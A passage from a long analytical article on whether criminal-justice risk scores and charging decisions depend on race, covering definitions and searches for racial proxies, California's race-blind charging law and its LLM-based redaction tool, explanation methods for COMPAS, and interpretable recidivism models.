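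The comparison also doesn't test COMPAS itself. The article calls ProPublica's file the COMPAS training data, but the file contains the scores that COMPAS produced. The regression learned to predict those scores. A model that must choose between "high" and "low" can exaggerate a gap between groups even without biased policing. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another have high scores, and a model can't distinguish between members of the same group. It is most accurate when it predicts "high" for everyone in the first group and "low" for everyone in the second.

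Their estimate that being Black raises a COMPAS score by 12% to 19% has a similar weakness. They write that they held criminal history constant, but it isn't among their published variables, which are age, sex, language, marital status, legal and custody status, and details of the assessment. Black defendants in Broward County had longer records on average, so the estimate probably includes the effect of those records. When Chouldechova adjusted for prior record, age, sex and charge, the racial difference in high-risk ratings shrank considerably but didn't disappear.

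Whether a constraint improves predictions of crime depends on how much of the gap in arrests comes from policing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much, but say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. That statement is too broad, because victims' descriptions of offenders provide such evidence for violent crime, though it is imperfect. They also note that reliable data on who commits crimes don't exist, which would make it equally hard to show that the rates are the same.

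One study they cite compares violent offending by race after adjusting for neighbourhood conditions and policing. This can help explain a difference in offending, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. They also cite Lantz and Wenger for an estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for an offence. According to the earlier account, Lantz and Wenger found only a slight difference between partners in the same crime, and a lower arrest rate for Black offenders overall.

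Their argument is more convincing for drug offences, where surveys suggest that racial groups use drugs at similar rates, but arrest rates differ. They suggest that developers avoid using drug arrests to predict recidivism. The exclusion theorem supports this for a score meant to predict violence, if drug arrests predict rearrest much better than they predict violent crime. A developer could test this by comparing people with and without drug arrests whose records are otherwise the same, using victim reports or confidential surveys to measure violence.

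## Can proxies for race be found in tables and in police reports?

A developer who wants to drop or correct proxies for race first has to find them. Every feature in a model can correlate with race, as Yang and Dobbie found in New York, so correlation alone isn't enough to identify the proxies. People also disagree about what a proxy is.

### What makes a feature a proxy?

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares the definitions that researchers and lawyers use. Under the simplest definition, a feature is a proxy for race if it is statistically associated with race. A stricter definition also requires that changing the feature would change some of the model's predictions.

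Even the stricter version seems to count too many features as proxies. Suppose a model predicts who will develop sickle cell anaemia, using a genetic test for the allele that causes it. The test result is associated with race and strongly influences the prediction. But the model uses it because of its direct link to the disease, and Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race.

Causal definitions of a proxy are based on how the feature, race and the prediction are connected. Kilbertus and colleagues call a feature a proxy only if race is among its causes. Prince and Schwarcz instead count a feature as a proxy if it is useful because of its association with race. In the clearest case, the feature would stop predicting the outcome once the model included each person's race. Other researchers test for substitution, where a model relies on a feature because race isn't among its inputs.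 They fit the model with and without race and compare the feature's weight.

Prior arrests meet some of these definitions and not others:

| A feature is a proxy for race if | Are prior arrests a proxy? |
|---|---|
| It is associated with race | Yes, in most US data |
| It is associated with race and influences the score | Yes, in most risk scores |
| Race is one of its causes | Yes, if police treat people differently by race, or if race affects living conditions that lead to arrests |
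| It is useful because of its association with race | Mostly no, since people with long records are rearrested more often within each racial group |
| Its weight rises when the developer removes race | Partly, by an amount that depends on the data |

Yang and Dobbie's invented example shows how to measure the last of these. Removing race from the model raised the weight on a prior record from 0.541 to 0.707, so about 23% of the new weight was standing in for race. The weights they reported from real data changed much less. Two people who disagree about whether prior arrests are a proxy may therefore agree on all the facts about a model but define "proxy" differently.

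The substitution test can also mislead. Tschantz describes two inputs that carry exactly the same information. Ridge regression, a common method, gives each input a weight of 0.5 when it has both and a weight of 1 when it has only one. An auditor could conclude that the first input is a proxy for the second, or the reverse, depending on which one they removed.

None of these definitions addresses the dispute over policing. Tschantz notes that using recorded reconvictions in place of actual reoffending could also be called proxying, but he sets that problem aside. Even the strictest test could find that prior arrests are not a racial proxy when they still reflect where police patrol, because uneven policing can make old arrests predict new ones within every racial group.

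Whether a feature is a proxy for race also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is strongly associated with race in the United States as a whole, not at all in Georgia, and strongly in Atlanta. A vendor could truthfully report no association in Georgia even if most of the tool's users there were in Atlanta. He concludes that no single definition is the right one and that being a proxy is a matter of degree. A rule against all proxies would ban almost every model unless it defined proxies very narrowly.

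### Searching a linear model

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, use the definition that combines association with influence. Their method applies to models that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results:

score = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

They look for proxies among the model's components. A component includes some share of each term, from none of it to all of it:

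P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

Allowing fractions matters because all of one term plus half of another may track race better than either term alone or both in full. If Z is race, the two measures are:

association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z))

influence = Var(P) / Var(score)

Association is the squared correlation between the component and race. Influence measures how much the component varies relative to the whole score. The auditor chooses a minimum for each, ε for association and δ for influence. A component that meets both minimums is a proxy.

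There are infinitely many components, so nobody can check them one by one. Yeom and colleagues instead ask a computer to find the values of α that

maximise Var(P), subject to association ≥ ε

If the most influential component that meets the condition has an influence below δ, the model has no proxy at that level. The researchers picture each component as an arrow. Its length is the component's standard deviation, and its angle to an arrow representing race shows how closely the two are correlated. Components with a strong enough association lie inside a cone around the race arrow, and the computer searches for the longest one. It searches twice, once for components positively correlated with race and once for those negatively correlated.

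This problem can be hard to solve exactly, so they also give a faster version, which replaces the component's standard deviation with the sum of its terms' standard deviations. The standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of its terms' standard deviations, so the faster version may overstate influence but never understates it. It can therefore flag components that aren't proxies, but if it finds nothing, the model has no proxy.

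### A proxy made from two columns

A small example shows why the search has to consider combinations. Suppose a score uses only age and prior arrests, and that each of these eight kinds of people is equally common:

| Age | Prior arrests, first group | Prior arrests, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 3 | 4 |

The model adds a point for each arrest and subtracts a point for every ten years of age:

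score = arrests − age/10

Age has the same distribution in both groups, so its association with race is 0. Arrests have an association of only 0.17, and someone guessing a person's group from their arrests alone would be right at most 62.5% of the time. An auditor who checked each column against a limit of, for example, 0.2 would approve both. But everyone in the first group scores −2 and everyone in the second scores −1, so the score's association with race is 1. This happens because subtracting age removes the only variation that obscured the difference in arrests between the groups.

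The example also shows how influence can exceed 1. The arrests term has a variance of 1.5 and the score has a variance of 0.25, so the influence of arrests is 6. Age cancels most of that variation in the final score.

Yeom and colleagues let an auditor exempt one input whose use seems justified. A proxy is then excused if what remains without that input is not a proxy, and if the full component is not much more strongly associated with race than the exempt input is. Suppose the auditor exempts arrests in the example. The first condition holds because only age remains, and age is not a proxy. The second fails because the combination of age and arrests has an association of 1 with race, while arrests alone have an association of only 0.17. The combination is therefore not excused, even though the auditor allowed the use of arrests.

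### Results on policing and crime data

Yeom and colleagues tried the search on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They used the records of 290,085 Black and white people with complete data. They didn't have the police department's model, so they trained a linear one on the same eight inputs, and it explained about 80% of the variation in the real scores. The table shows the most influential component at each level of association with race:

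| Minimum association | Equivalent correlation | Greatest influence found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
| 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The model contained only weak proxies, because its components were either loosely associated with race or had little effect on the score. Gang membership was the input most closely associated with race. When the researchers exempted it, every remaining proxy had an association below 0.033. They consider gang membership a plausible cause of involvement in violence, but police decide whom to record as a gang member.

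The search behind this result examined a copy of the model, so it could have missed other uses of race-correlated inputs in the 20% of variation that the copy didn't capture. The search also compared only people already on the list, so it can't show whether the police had good reason to put them there.

The second dataset covers 1,994 US communities, with 1990 census data and 1995 crime figures from the FBI. Yeom and colleagues removed the columns that recorded race directly and those with missing data, then trained a model to predict violent crime from the remaining 90 columns. They defined race as the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents.

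The single column most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73. The search found a component that combined 58 columns and had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. Its influence was so high because other inputs cancelled most of its variation, as age did in the small example. Exempting any one column made little difference, since related columns could form nearly the same proxy.

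Yeom and colleagues also say that the model amplified bias, because its predictions had an association of 0.65 with race, compared with 0.48 for actual violent crime. Much of that increase may arise because the model's predictions leave out the variation in crime that its inputs can't explain. Removing variation unrelated to race raises the correlation with race, even if the model treats race-correlated inputs no differently from others.

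The method can't find every kind of proxy. Suppose a file has two yes-or-no columns. Everyone in one racial group has two yeses or two noes, and everyone in the other has one of each. If all four patterns are equally common, neither column is correlated with race, and neither is any weighted sum of them. A decision tree could still identify everyone's group by checking whether the answers match. Many risk models can combine inputs this way, so an auditor would need a different search for those models.

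### California's race-blind charging law

Police reports are harder to audit than tables because race can show up anywhere in the text. A name, a street or a hairstyle can suggest someone's race, while the word "black" may only describe a car. California prosecutors have had to deal with this problem since January 2025, when the state began requiring them to make an initial charging decision from documents with certain racial information removed. They then review the full file as usual.

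Prosecutors' offices may exclude crimes listed in the law from race-blind review, and other types of case if they record their reasons, according to the California Department of Justice announcement *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors*. The text of the law published by Counsel Stack also allows the initial review to include the suspect's criminal history, so prosecutors who follow the law may still see prior arrests, which vary with race.

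California's rules require offices to remove people's names, descriptions of skin colour, and explicit mentions of race or ethnicity. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a tool they had developed for this purpose. It uses the language model GPT-4.1 to find the narrative in a police report and replace racial information with labels such as "Victim 1". It also removes locations, hair colour, hairstyle and eye colour, which the state doesn't require. At least half of California's county prosecutors use bc2, and it supported blind reviews of at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

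The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states through public records requests. To check whether bc2 removes what it should, they used 1,067 reports with longer narratives and no sign that an agency had already hidden details. A more capable model, GPT-5.5, looked for anything bc2 had missed, and the researchers corrected its results using a sample of reports that a person had checked. These are the shares of narratives with at least one mention of each kind:

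| | Before redaction | After bc2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 97.8% | 2.1% |
| Explicit race or ethnicity | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Physical description | 23.1% | 1.1% |
| Location | 97.8% | 3.8% |

Only about a quarter of the original narratives mentioned race explicitly, so deleting those words alone would leave most reports unchanged. After bc2 processed the narratives, 3.3% still contained something from the state's three categories. The first version of the tool left at least one item that bc2 targets, including locations, in 30.0% of narratives, while the latest version leaves one in 6.7%. Much of the improvement came from fixing errors that the researchers found during testing, such as missed abbreviations like "B/M" for a Black man. They used the same reports to find the errors and measure the improvement, so the tool may do somewhat worse on new reports.

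Walia and colleagues collected figures for 2025 from 15 California offices that gave reasons for incomplete blind reviews. Prosecutors there completed blind reviews in about 85% of the roughly 71,000 cases referred for one. The most common reason for an incomplete review, in about 3,700 cases (5% of referrals), was that the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. Missed redactions accounted for about 1,100 cases.

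### How much race remains in a redacted report

A report can meet the state's rules and still let a reader guess a suspect's race. Walia and colleagues measured this on 1,445 reports, each with one arrested person whose race the police had recorded. About 55% of these people were white, 36% Black and 9% Asian, Hispanic or from another group.

The researchers used another language model, grok-4.3, to score the cues in each narrative. For each kind of cue, such as clothing, vehicles, religion or housing, the model first checked whether the narrative contained any. If so, it gave a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly those cues suggested that the person was not white, where 50 meant no evidence either way. It also rated how well the facts fitted each of 13 types of offence. The researchers had tried other language models, but most rarely gave scores far from 50.

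They then trained logistic regressions to predict from these scores whether each person was white. One used every cue, another left out the cues that the state's rules remove, and a third left out everything bc2 targets. A baseline model used only the alleged offence, the county's demographics and basic facts about the text, such as how many times it mentioned race. Each prediction came from a model trained on all the other reports.

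A prosecutor knows which county a case comes from, so Walia and colleagues calculated AUC within each county and then averaged the results.

| Information available | Within-county AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| What the state's rules leave | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| What bc2 leaves | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| Baseline | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

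Walia and colleagues report that bc2 removes 43.1% of the racial signal left by the state's rules. They treat the baseline as the lowest level that redaction could reach, so the calculation is:

(0.702 − 0.627) / (0.702 − 0.529) = 0.075 / 0.173 = 43.4%

The small difference comes from rounding the AUCs. By the same arithmetic, the state's rules leave 59% of the original signal above the baseline, and bc2 leaves 34%. The decimal in 43.1% is more precise than the data justify. Moving the baseline alone to either end of its confidence interval would change the result to 37% or 65%.

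The figure of 0.627 is also an estimate for perfect redaction, because the researchers removed cue scores from their regressions instead of scoring the text that bc2 produced. They told the language model to consider one kind of cue at a time, but gave it the whole narrative. If "B/M" affected its score for clothing, for example, the regressions would overstate what remains after redaction. But some agencies had hidden names and other details before releasing their reports, so the originals that prosecutors see may reveal more than 0.821 suggests. Experienced prosecutors may also be better or worse than a language model at recognising the cues.

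As a check, Walia and colleagues converted the unredacted narratives into lists of 256 numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a different kind of model on those lists. Its AUC was only 0.673. They think 1,445 reports were too few for that model to learn from. An auditor using only this check would have badly underestimated how much the narratives reveal.

### What a prosecutor still needs to read

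Much of what remains is information that a prosecutor needs to decide whether to charge someone, such as the alleged offence. Some offences are more common in cases against one racial group than another. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of a single district attorney's office, predicted whether a case had a Black suspect from the type of crime alone, with an AUC of 0.63. The AUC rose to 0.75 with the redacted report and 0.92 with the full file. A member of the research team who read the redacted reports did about as well as the model that used only the type of crime.

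A victim's own words can also reveal race, for instance if the victim speaks African American Vernacular English. Walia and colleagues think prosecutors should usually see such quotations unchanged, because rewriting them could alter the evidence. The tool does translate foreign-language text into English and marks it as a translation, which hides the original language but may lose some of the meaning. The tool leaves in the sex of the people involved because, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues explain, it may help a prosecutor judge whether both people started a fight.

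Locations are a harder case because they may be relevant to the charge. A street name rarely helps show whether someone committed an assault, but the distance between two places might matter to an alibi, which the prosecutor can check later in the full file. Locations are among the strongest reasons bc2 hides more than the state's rules require, and Walia and colleagues recommend that California mandate their removal.

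Hiding race might also fail in a way that AUC doesn't measure. In a county where most suspects belong to one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may assume that every unnamed suspect does too. Walia and colleagues suggest that such a prosecutor could then treat everyone equally harshly.

### Does blinding change charging decisions?

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues ran the first pilot of blind charging in a large US county in 2019 and 2020. Prosecutors read a redacted report and recorded a preliminary decision, then made a final decision a day or two later with the full file. If they changed their minds, they had to explain why. The researchers compared just over 400 felony cases that had a blind review with others from the same period that didn't. These are the shares that prosecutors eventually charged:

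| Suspect | With a blind review | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
| Asian | 47% | 53% |
| All | 57% | 52% |

The researchers chose cases at random, but supervisors could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the blind review, so the two sets of cases were not fully comparable. After adjusting for the type of crime, the suspect's record, the prosecutor and other details, the researchers estimated that a blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9 (confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4), which was not a statistically significant effect. The increase for Hispanic suspects looks large, but it also was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. A study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

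The office also had little apparent bias to remove. In the six years before the pilot, its prosecutors had charged Black, Hispanic and white suspects at similar rates once the researchers accounted for case details.

Redaction may have the side effect of making prosecutors' preliminary decisions harsher. Prosecutors chose to charge in 68% of cases after reading the redacted report, but in only 57% after seeing the full file. They changed their decision in 144 of 416 cases, and about two thirds of these changes were from charging to dismissing. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may be harsher towards people without names, or may have expected the full file to contain more evidence. Prosecutors may also have chosen to charge whenever they were unsure. Whatever the reason, blind decisions only loosely constrain final decisions if prosecutors revise them this often.

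Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on how much bias blinding could remove. Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019), in *Race and Class*, gave prosecutors invented cases and varied the suspect's race at random. They found no evidence of racial bias in charging, according to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, though prosecutors might behave differently with real cases. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black people about as often as similar white people. But Starr and Rehavi studied 36,659 people in the federal system and, according to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, traced much of the racial gap in sentences to prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimums.

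Grand jurors in some places see a defendant's name but not their race, which allows a partial natural test of discrimination based on names. In *Are Juries Racially Discriminatory?*, Hoekstra, Oh and Tangvatcharapong (2025) compared defendants with and without distinctively Black names. They found no discrimination in the decision to prosecute felonies, and estimated that jurors' racial bias explains at most 0.3% of the gap in felony convictions between Black and white people. Grand jurors are members of the public, so the result may not apply to prosecutors.

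Blinding could even increase disparities if some prosecutors use their discretion to offset disparities that arose earlier. Shaffer (2023), in *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline*, studied North Carolina court records from 2010 to 2019 and compared how much prior convictions added to the sentences of Black and white defendants. She found evidence that some prosecutors reduce racial disparities in sentences. Shaffer describes a white man and a Black man arrested in the same county in July 2017 on separate charges of breaking and entering. Both had one earlier conviction for breaking and entering and two for possessing cocaine. If police had searched the Black man more often, his drug convictions might be less informative about his conduct than the white man's were. A prosecutor who doesn't know the men's race can't take that into account.

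Shaffer's argument turns on the same question as the dispute over adjusting risk scores by race, which is whether equal records reflect equal conduct.

A much larger randomised trial, also called *Blind Justice*, may soon give a better answer about charging. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered it with about 49,000 planned cases at five sites. A computer would assign about 34,000 cases to blind review and the rest to the usual procedure. The main outcome is whether blind review narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. The researchers also planned to test whether it changes the overall charging rate.

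They calculated that the trial would have an 81% chance of detecting an effect if prosecutors had been charging Black and Hispanic people 2.75 percentage points more often and blind review removed 90% of that gap. If the gap at these sites is much smaller, as it seemed to be in the pilot county, the trial could miss a real effect. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but they didn't report its results.

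## Can a risk score's reliance on race be read from its explanation?

An auditor who can't see or follow a score's formula needs another way to find out what the score depends on. The usual approach is an explanation, a separate calculation that estimates how much each input matters. The long argument over whether COMPAS depends on race is largely about one such explanation.

### Three ways to measure an input's influence

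The simplest method is to fit a regression to people's scores:

score = a + b × age + c × prior arrests + d × race

If d isn't zero, people of different races with the same age and record tend to get different scores. The analyst can check this using the scores and some facts about each person, without access to the model.

Permutation importance requires the model or a copy of it. The analyst shuffles one input's values among people and checks how much worse the predictions become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on an input as:

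reliance = error after shuffling / error before shuffling

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the error.

Shapley values divide one person's prediction among the inputs. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. The analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how far each moves the prediction, and averages over every possible order. With N inputs, the credit for input i is:

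φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The credits add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to calculate v(S). The conditional version averages the scores of people who share the known values. The interventional version keeps the known values and fills in the others at random, which ignores any correlation between the known values and the others.

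### Two inputs with nearly the same information

These methods can disagree when inputs are correlated. Suppose 90 of 100 Black people live in North and 90 of 100 white people live in South. The rearrest rate is 40% in North and 20% in South for both races. A neighbourhood model gives everyone their neighbourhood's rate. A race model gives every Black person 40% and every white person 20%. The models agree on 180 of the 200 people, and the mean squared error is 0.200 for the neighbourhood model and 0.204 for the race model.

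Both models give a Black person in North a score of 40%, which is 10 points above the average. The last two rows of the table show how many of those points are attributed to race.

| Measure of race's influence | Neighbourhood model | Race model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on race in a regression on race alone | 16 points | 20 points |
| Weight on race in a regression on race and neighbourhood | 0 points | 20 points |
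| Reliance, shuffling race among everyone | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Reliance, shuffling race among neighbours only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley credit, interventional | 0 points | 10 points |
| Shapley credit, conditional | 4 points | 6 points |

Black people's average score in the neighbourhood model is 38%, so learning that the person is Black raises the expected score by 8 points if the neighbourhood is not yet known. If the neighbourhood is already known, the expected score doesn't change. The 4 points in the conditional row are the average of these two changes.

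Shuffling race among neighbours makes the race model appear not to rely on race, its only input. Fisher and colleagues designed this version to measure the information that only one input provides, and here race provides no information about rearrest beyond what neighbourhood does.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends interventional Shapley values for explaining a model and conditional Shapley values for exploring relationships in the data. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), conditional values spread credit between correlated inputs, which can expose hidden dependencies. An auditor looking for proxies would therefore learn more from conditional values.

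A credit of zero also doesn't mean that groups get similar scores. The neighbourhood model's interventional credit for race is zero, but its average score is 38% for Black people and 22% for white people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that in a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of a protected attribute such as race is an exact test for equal score distributions. It also gives a counterexample when inputs are dependent.

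Both versions have other problems. Filling in values at random can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old first arrested at 30, and the model's predictions for them may mean little. The conditional version's results depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose a score is 10 points above average, and race alone would account for 8 points and prior arrests alone for 6. With two inputs, race gets 6 points of credit and arrests get 4. If the analyst adds an exact duplicate of the race column, each of the three columns gets 3.3. The original race column's credit falls by almost half, although the scores are the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results.

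Developers can also make explanations that conceal a model's reliance on race.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, but ProPublica found that race still helped to predict its scores. The journalists fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants, with a score of 5 or more as the outcome:

log odds of a higher-risk score = −1.526 + 0.477 × Black + 1.308 × under 25 − 1.356 × over 45 + 0.269 × priors + terms for sex, charge, later arrest and other racial groups

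This is the source of the finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than similar white defendants. The 45% figure holds for a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior record and no later arrest, whose chance of a higher-risk score is 26% if he is Black and 18% if he is white. If he has ten priors, the chances are 84% and 76%, a relative difference of only 10%. The corresponding figure for the violence score was 77%.

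Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker replied in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that the regression handled age too crudely. They reasoned that people with no earlier record should have the lowest possible raw score for their age. If COMPAS subtracted a fixed amount for each year of age, as its guide for practitioners implied, the lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead the line was bent, with the lowest violence score falling by 0.205 a year up to about age 22, by 0.070 a year up to about 35, and more slowly after that.

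ProPublica put everyone under 25 in one category. The violence score on the reconstructed curve falls by 0.92 between ages 18 and 24, more than it falls over the next ten years. If Black defendants in that category were younger on average than white defendants, some of the effect of age would appear in the regression as an effect of race.

Rudin, Wang and Coker then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. These are the typical errors (root mean squared error) in raw score points:

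| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosting | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding race reduced the error by about 2% to 3%. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

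A small change in error can still hide a noticeable difference between groups. For the general score, adding race to the linear model reduces the mean squared error by about 0.0125. If half the defendants are Black and race is unrelated to the other inputs, a racial difference of about 0.22 points would be enough to produce that reduction:

√(0.0125 / 0.25) ≈ 0.22

That is a rough estimate, but on the reconstructed curve it is about the same as the effect of being four years younger, for someone under 33. The table therefore supports only the claim that race adds little to the prediction of any one person's score. The average difference may not be negligible.

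Neither side had all of COMPAS's inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. Race could predict the part of the score left unexplained because it correlates with those answers. The three researchers had also found surprisingly little sign that COMPAS depended on criminal history. They had counted charges, however, and Northpointe replied that the tool counts arrests. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) repeated the analysis with arrests in a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, and saw a somewhat clearer relationship.

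Northpointe also called the formula in its guide a "clearly informal description" and said the guide wasn't meant to cover transformations of the inputs. Rudin and colleagues objected that the description was an equation, so readers would naturally take it literally.

ProPublica's regression shows that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants who were similar on the variables it included. It doesn't show whether the difference came from the broad age categories, questionnaire answers missing from the data, or an input that acts as a proxy for race. The reply shows that a formula with little role for race beyond age and record could produce fairly similar scores, but not that COMPAS uses such a formula. Both analyses hold criminal history constant, so neither measures racial differences that enter the score through the record itself.

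### Reliance across all models that fit well

Instead of trusting one approximation of COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues considered every model of a given type that predicts its scores about equally well. They called the result model class reliance:

[lowest reliance, highest reliance] among models with error ≤ error of a reference model + ε

In the earlier example, an analyst who accepted a 2% increase in error would have to include both the neighbourhood model and the race model. The range for race would run from 1.00 to at least 1.08, so the analyst could conclude that a model can predict accurately without race, but that an accurate model may still use it.

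Fisher and colleagues studied the COMPAS violence scores of 3,373 Black and white defendants. They used 500 people to set up a flexible class of models and the rest to measure reliance. They set ε at 10% of the error they had estimated for the first 500. The table shows the results when they shuffled each set of inputs together:

| Inputs shuffled | Reliance of the reference model | Range across good models |
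|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, number of priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

At least one good model didn't rely on race or sex at all. When the researchers shuffled those two inputs, no good model's error rose by more than 56%, and allowing for sampling error raised that limit to 73%. They concluded that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest role in COMPAS, and a smaller role than age, priors and the type of charge.

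This evidence is stronger than a single regression because it doesn't depend on choosing the right curve for age. But it assumes that at least one of the good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies for them that are missing from the data. Nobody can check this assumption without COMPAS's formula. The range also combines race with sex, so some or all of the reliance could come from sex.

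The more important limitation is that the number of priors counts as a legitimate input. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior misdemeanour convictions may act as a proxy for race because of unequal arrest rates. Any such influence falls in the second row of the table.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) found a similar overlap in models that predict recidivism itself, using data on 7,214 Broward defendants. Among logistic regressions and decision trees that predicted well, race tended to be important only when prior criminal history was not. An auditor who looked at only one of these models could conclude that race matters or that it doesn't, depending on which one the developer chose.

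### The case for models that people can read

To avoid these problems, Rudin recommends using models that people can read instead of explaining secret or complicated ones. A defendant can then check the calculation. One person in the Broward data had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but the lowest possible COMPAS violence score. Rudin, Wang and Coker suspect an error in the inputs but couldn't confirm it without the formula. A judge who knows how many points each factor adds can also better decide how much to adjust for something the score leaves out, such as drug treatment.

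In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores even though the company doesn't disclose how it calculates them. The court rejected a defendant's claim that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, but it required reports with the scores to include a warning to judges about the undisclosed method.

The case for readable models is much stronger if they predict as well as complicated ones. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds on 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 records from Kentucky. The models predicted six types of recidivism over six months and two years. In Kentucky, the best readable model's AUC was within 0.015 of the best complicated model's on every task. In Broward, the largest gap was 0.026.

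Their simplest models fit in a table. Each line below adds one point to a person's risk of any new offence within two years:

| | Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| One point | Age 31 or younger | At least 2 prior arrests |
| One point | At least 4 prior misdemeanour charges | At least 3 prior arrests |
| One point | A charge within the last three years | At least 5 prior arrests |

The total converts to a probability with this formula:

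risk = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points))

No points means a risk of 12%, one point 27%, two points 50% and three points 73%.

Wang and colleagues checked fairness only in Kentucky, because the Broward sample was too small to divide by race. They compared the three-line table with an Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few combinations, and with the Public Safety Assessment. These are the AUCs for the same two-year outcome:

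| Model | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-line table | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.620 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.696 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.692 | 0.713 | 0.653 |

Both new models were also approximately calibrated for Black and white people. The Public Safety Assessment wasn't calibrated at its highest scores, though few people received those scores. All three did worse for people in the "Other" group, who made up 2.5% of the sample.

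The results support Rudin's view that courts don't need secret models, but the easiest model to read wasn't the most accurate. The three-line table's AUC was about 0.04 below that of the Explainable Boosting Machine, which can require a graph for every input. Another of the accurate models had 28 yes-or-no conditions, which a judge could check, but not quickly.

### What a readable model can't explain

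The COMPAS dispute could not settle where racial differences in scores came from. In the Kentucky table, any such difference must come from the number of prior arrests, which is the table's only input. But the table doesn't show why that number differs by race.

Someone with five prior arrests may have offended more often than someone with two, or police may have caught them more often. The table gives them risks of 73% and 27% either way. (Wang and colleagues counted only charges that led to convictions in Kentucky.)

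Wang and colleagues leave open which inputs are biased against particular groups, which they say is a subjective decision. A readable model makes that decision easier to act on. If a state concluded that police enforce drug laws unequally, it could stop counting drug arrests and see exactly whose scores would change. To decide whether to make that change, the state would still need evidence about offending that the model doesn't contain.

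## Can race be located inside a language model?

Anyone can read the three lines of the Kentucky table, and even a secret score such as COMPAS uses a fixed list of answers. A language model works from text instead, which it splits into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and training determines what those numbers represent. The model could combine a name, a street and a turn of phrase into something that tracks race, without any labeled column where a reader could see it.

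Even redacted police reports reveal something about a suspect's race, so deleting the obvious cues may not be enough to hide it. Researchers can test whether a model detects the remaining cues by changing the text and comparing the model's answers, or by examining its activations, though in criminal justice they have mostly compared answers.

### Language models as recidivism predictors

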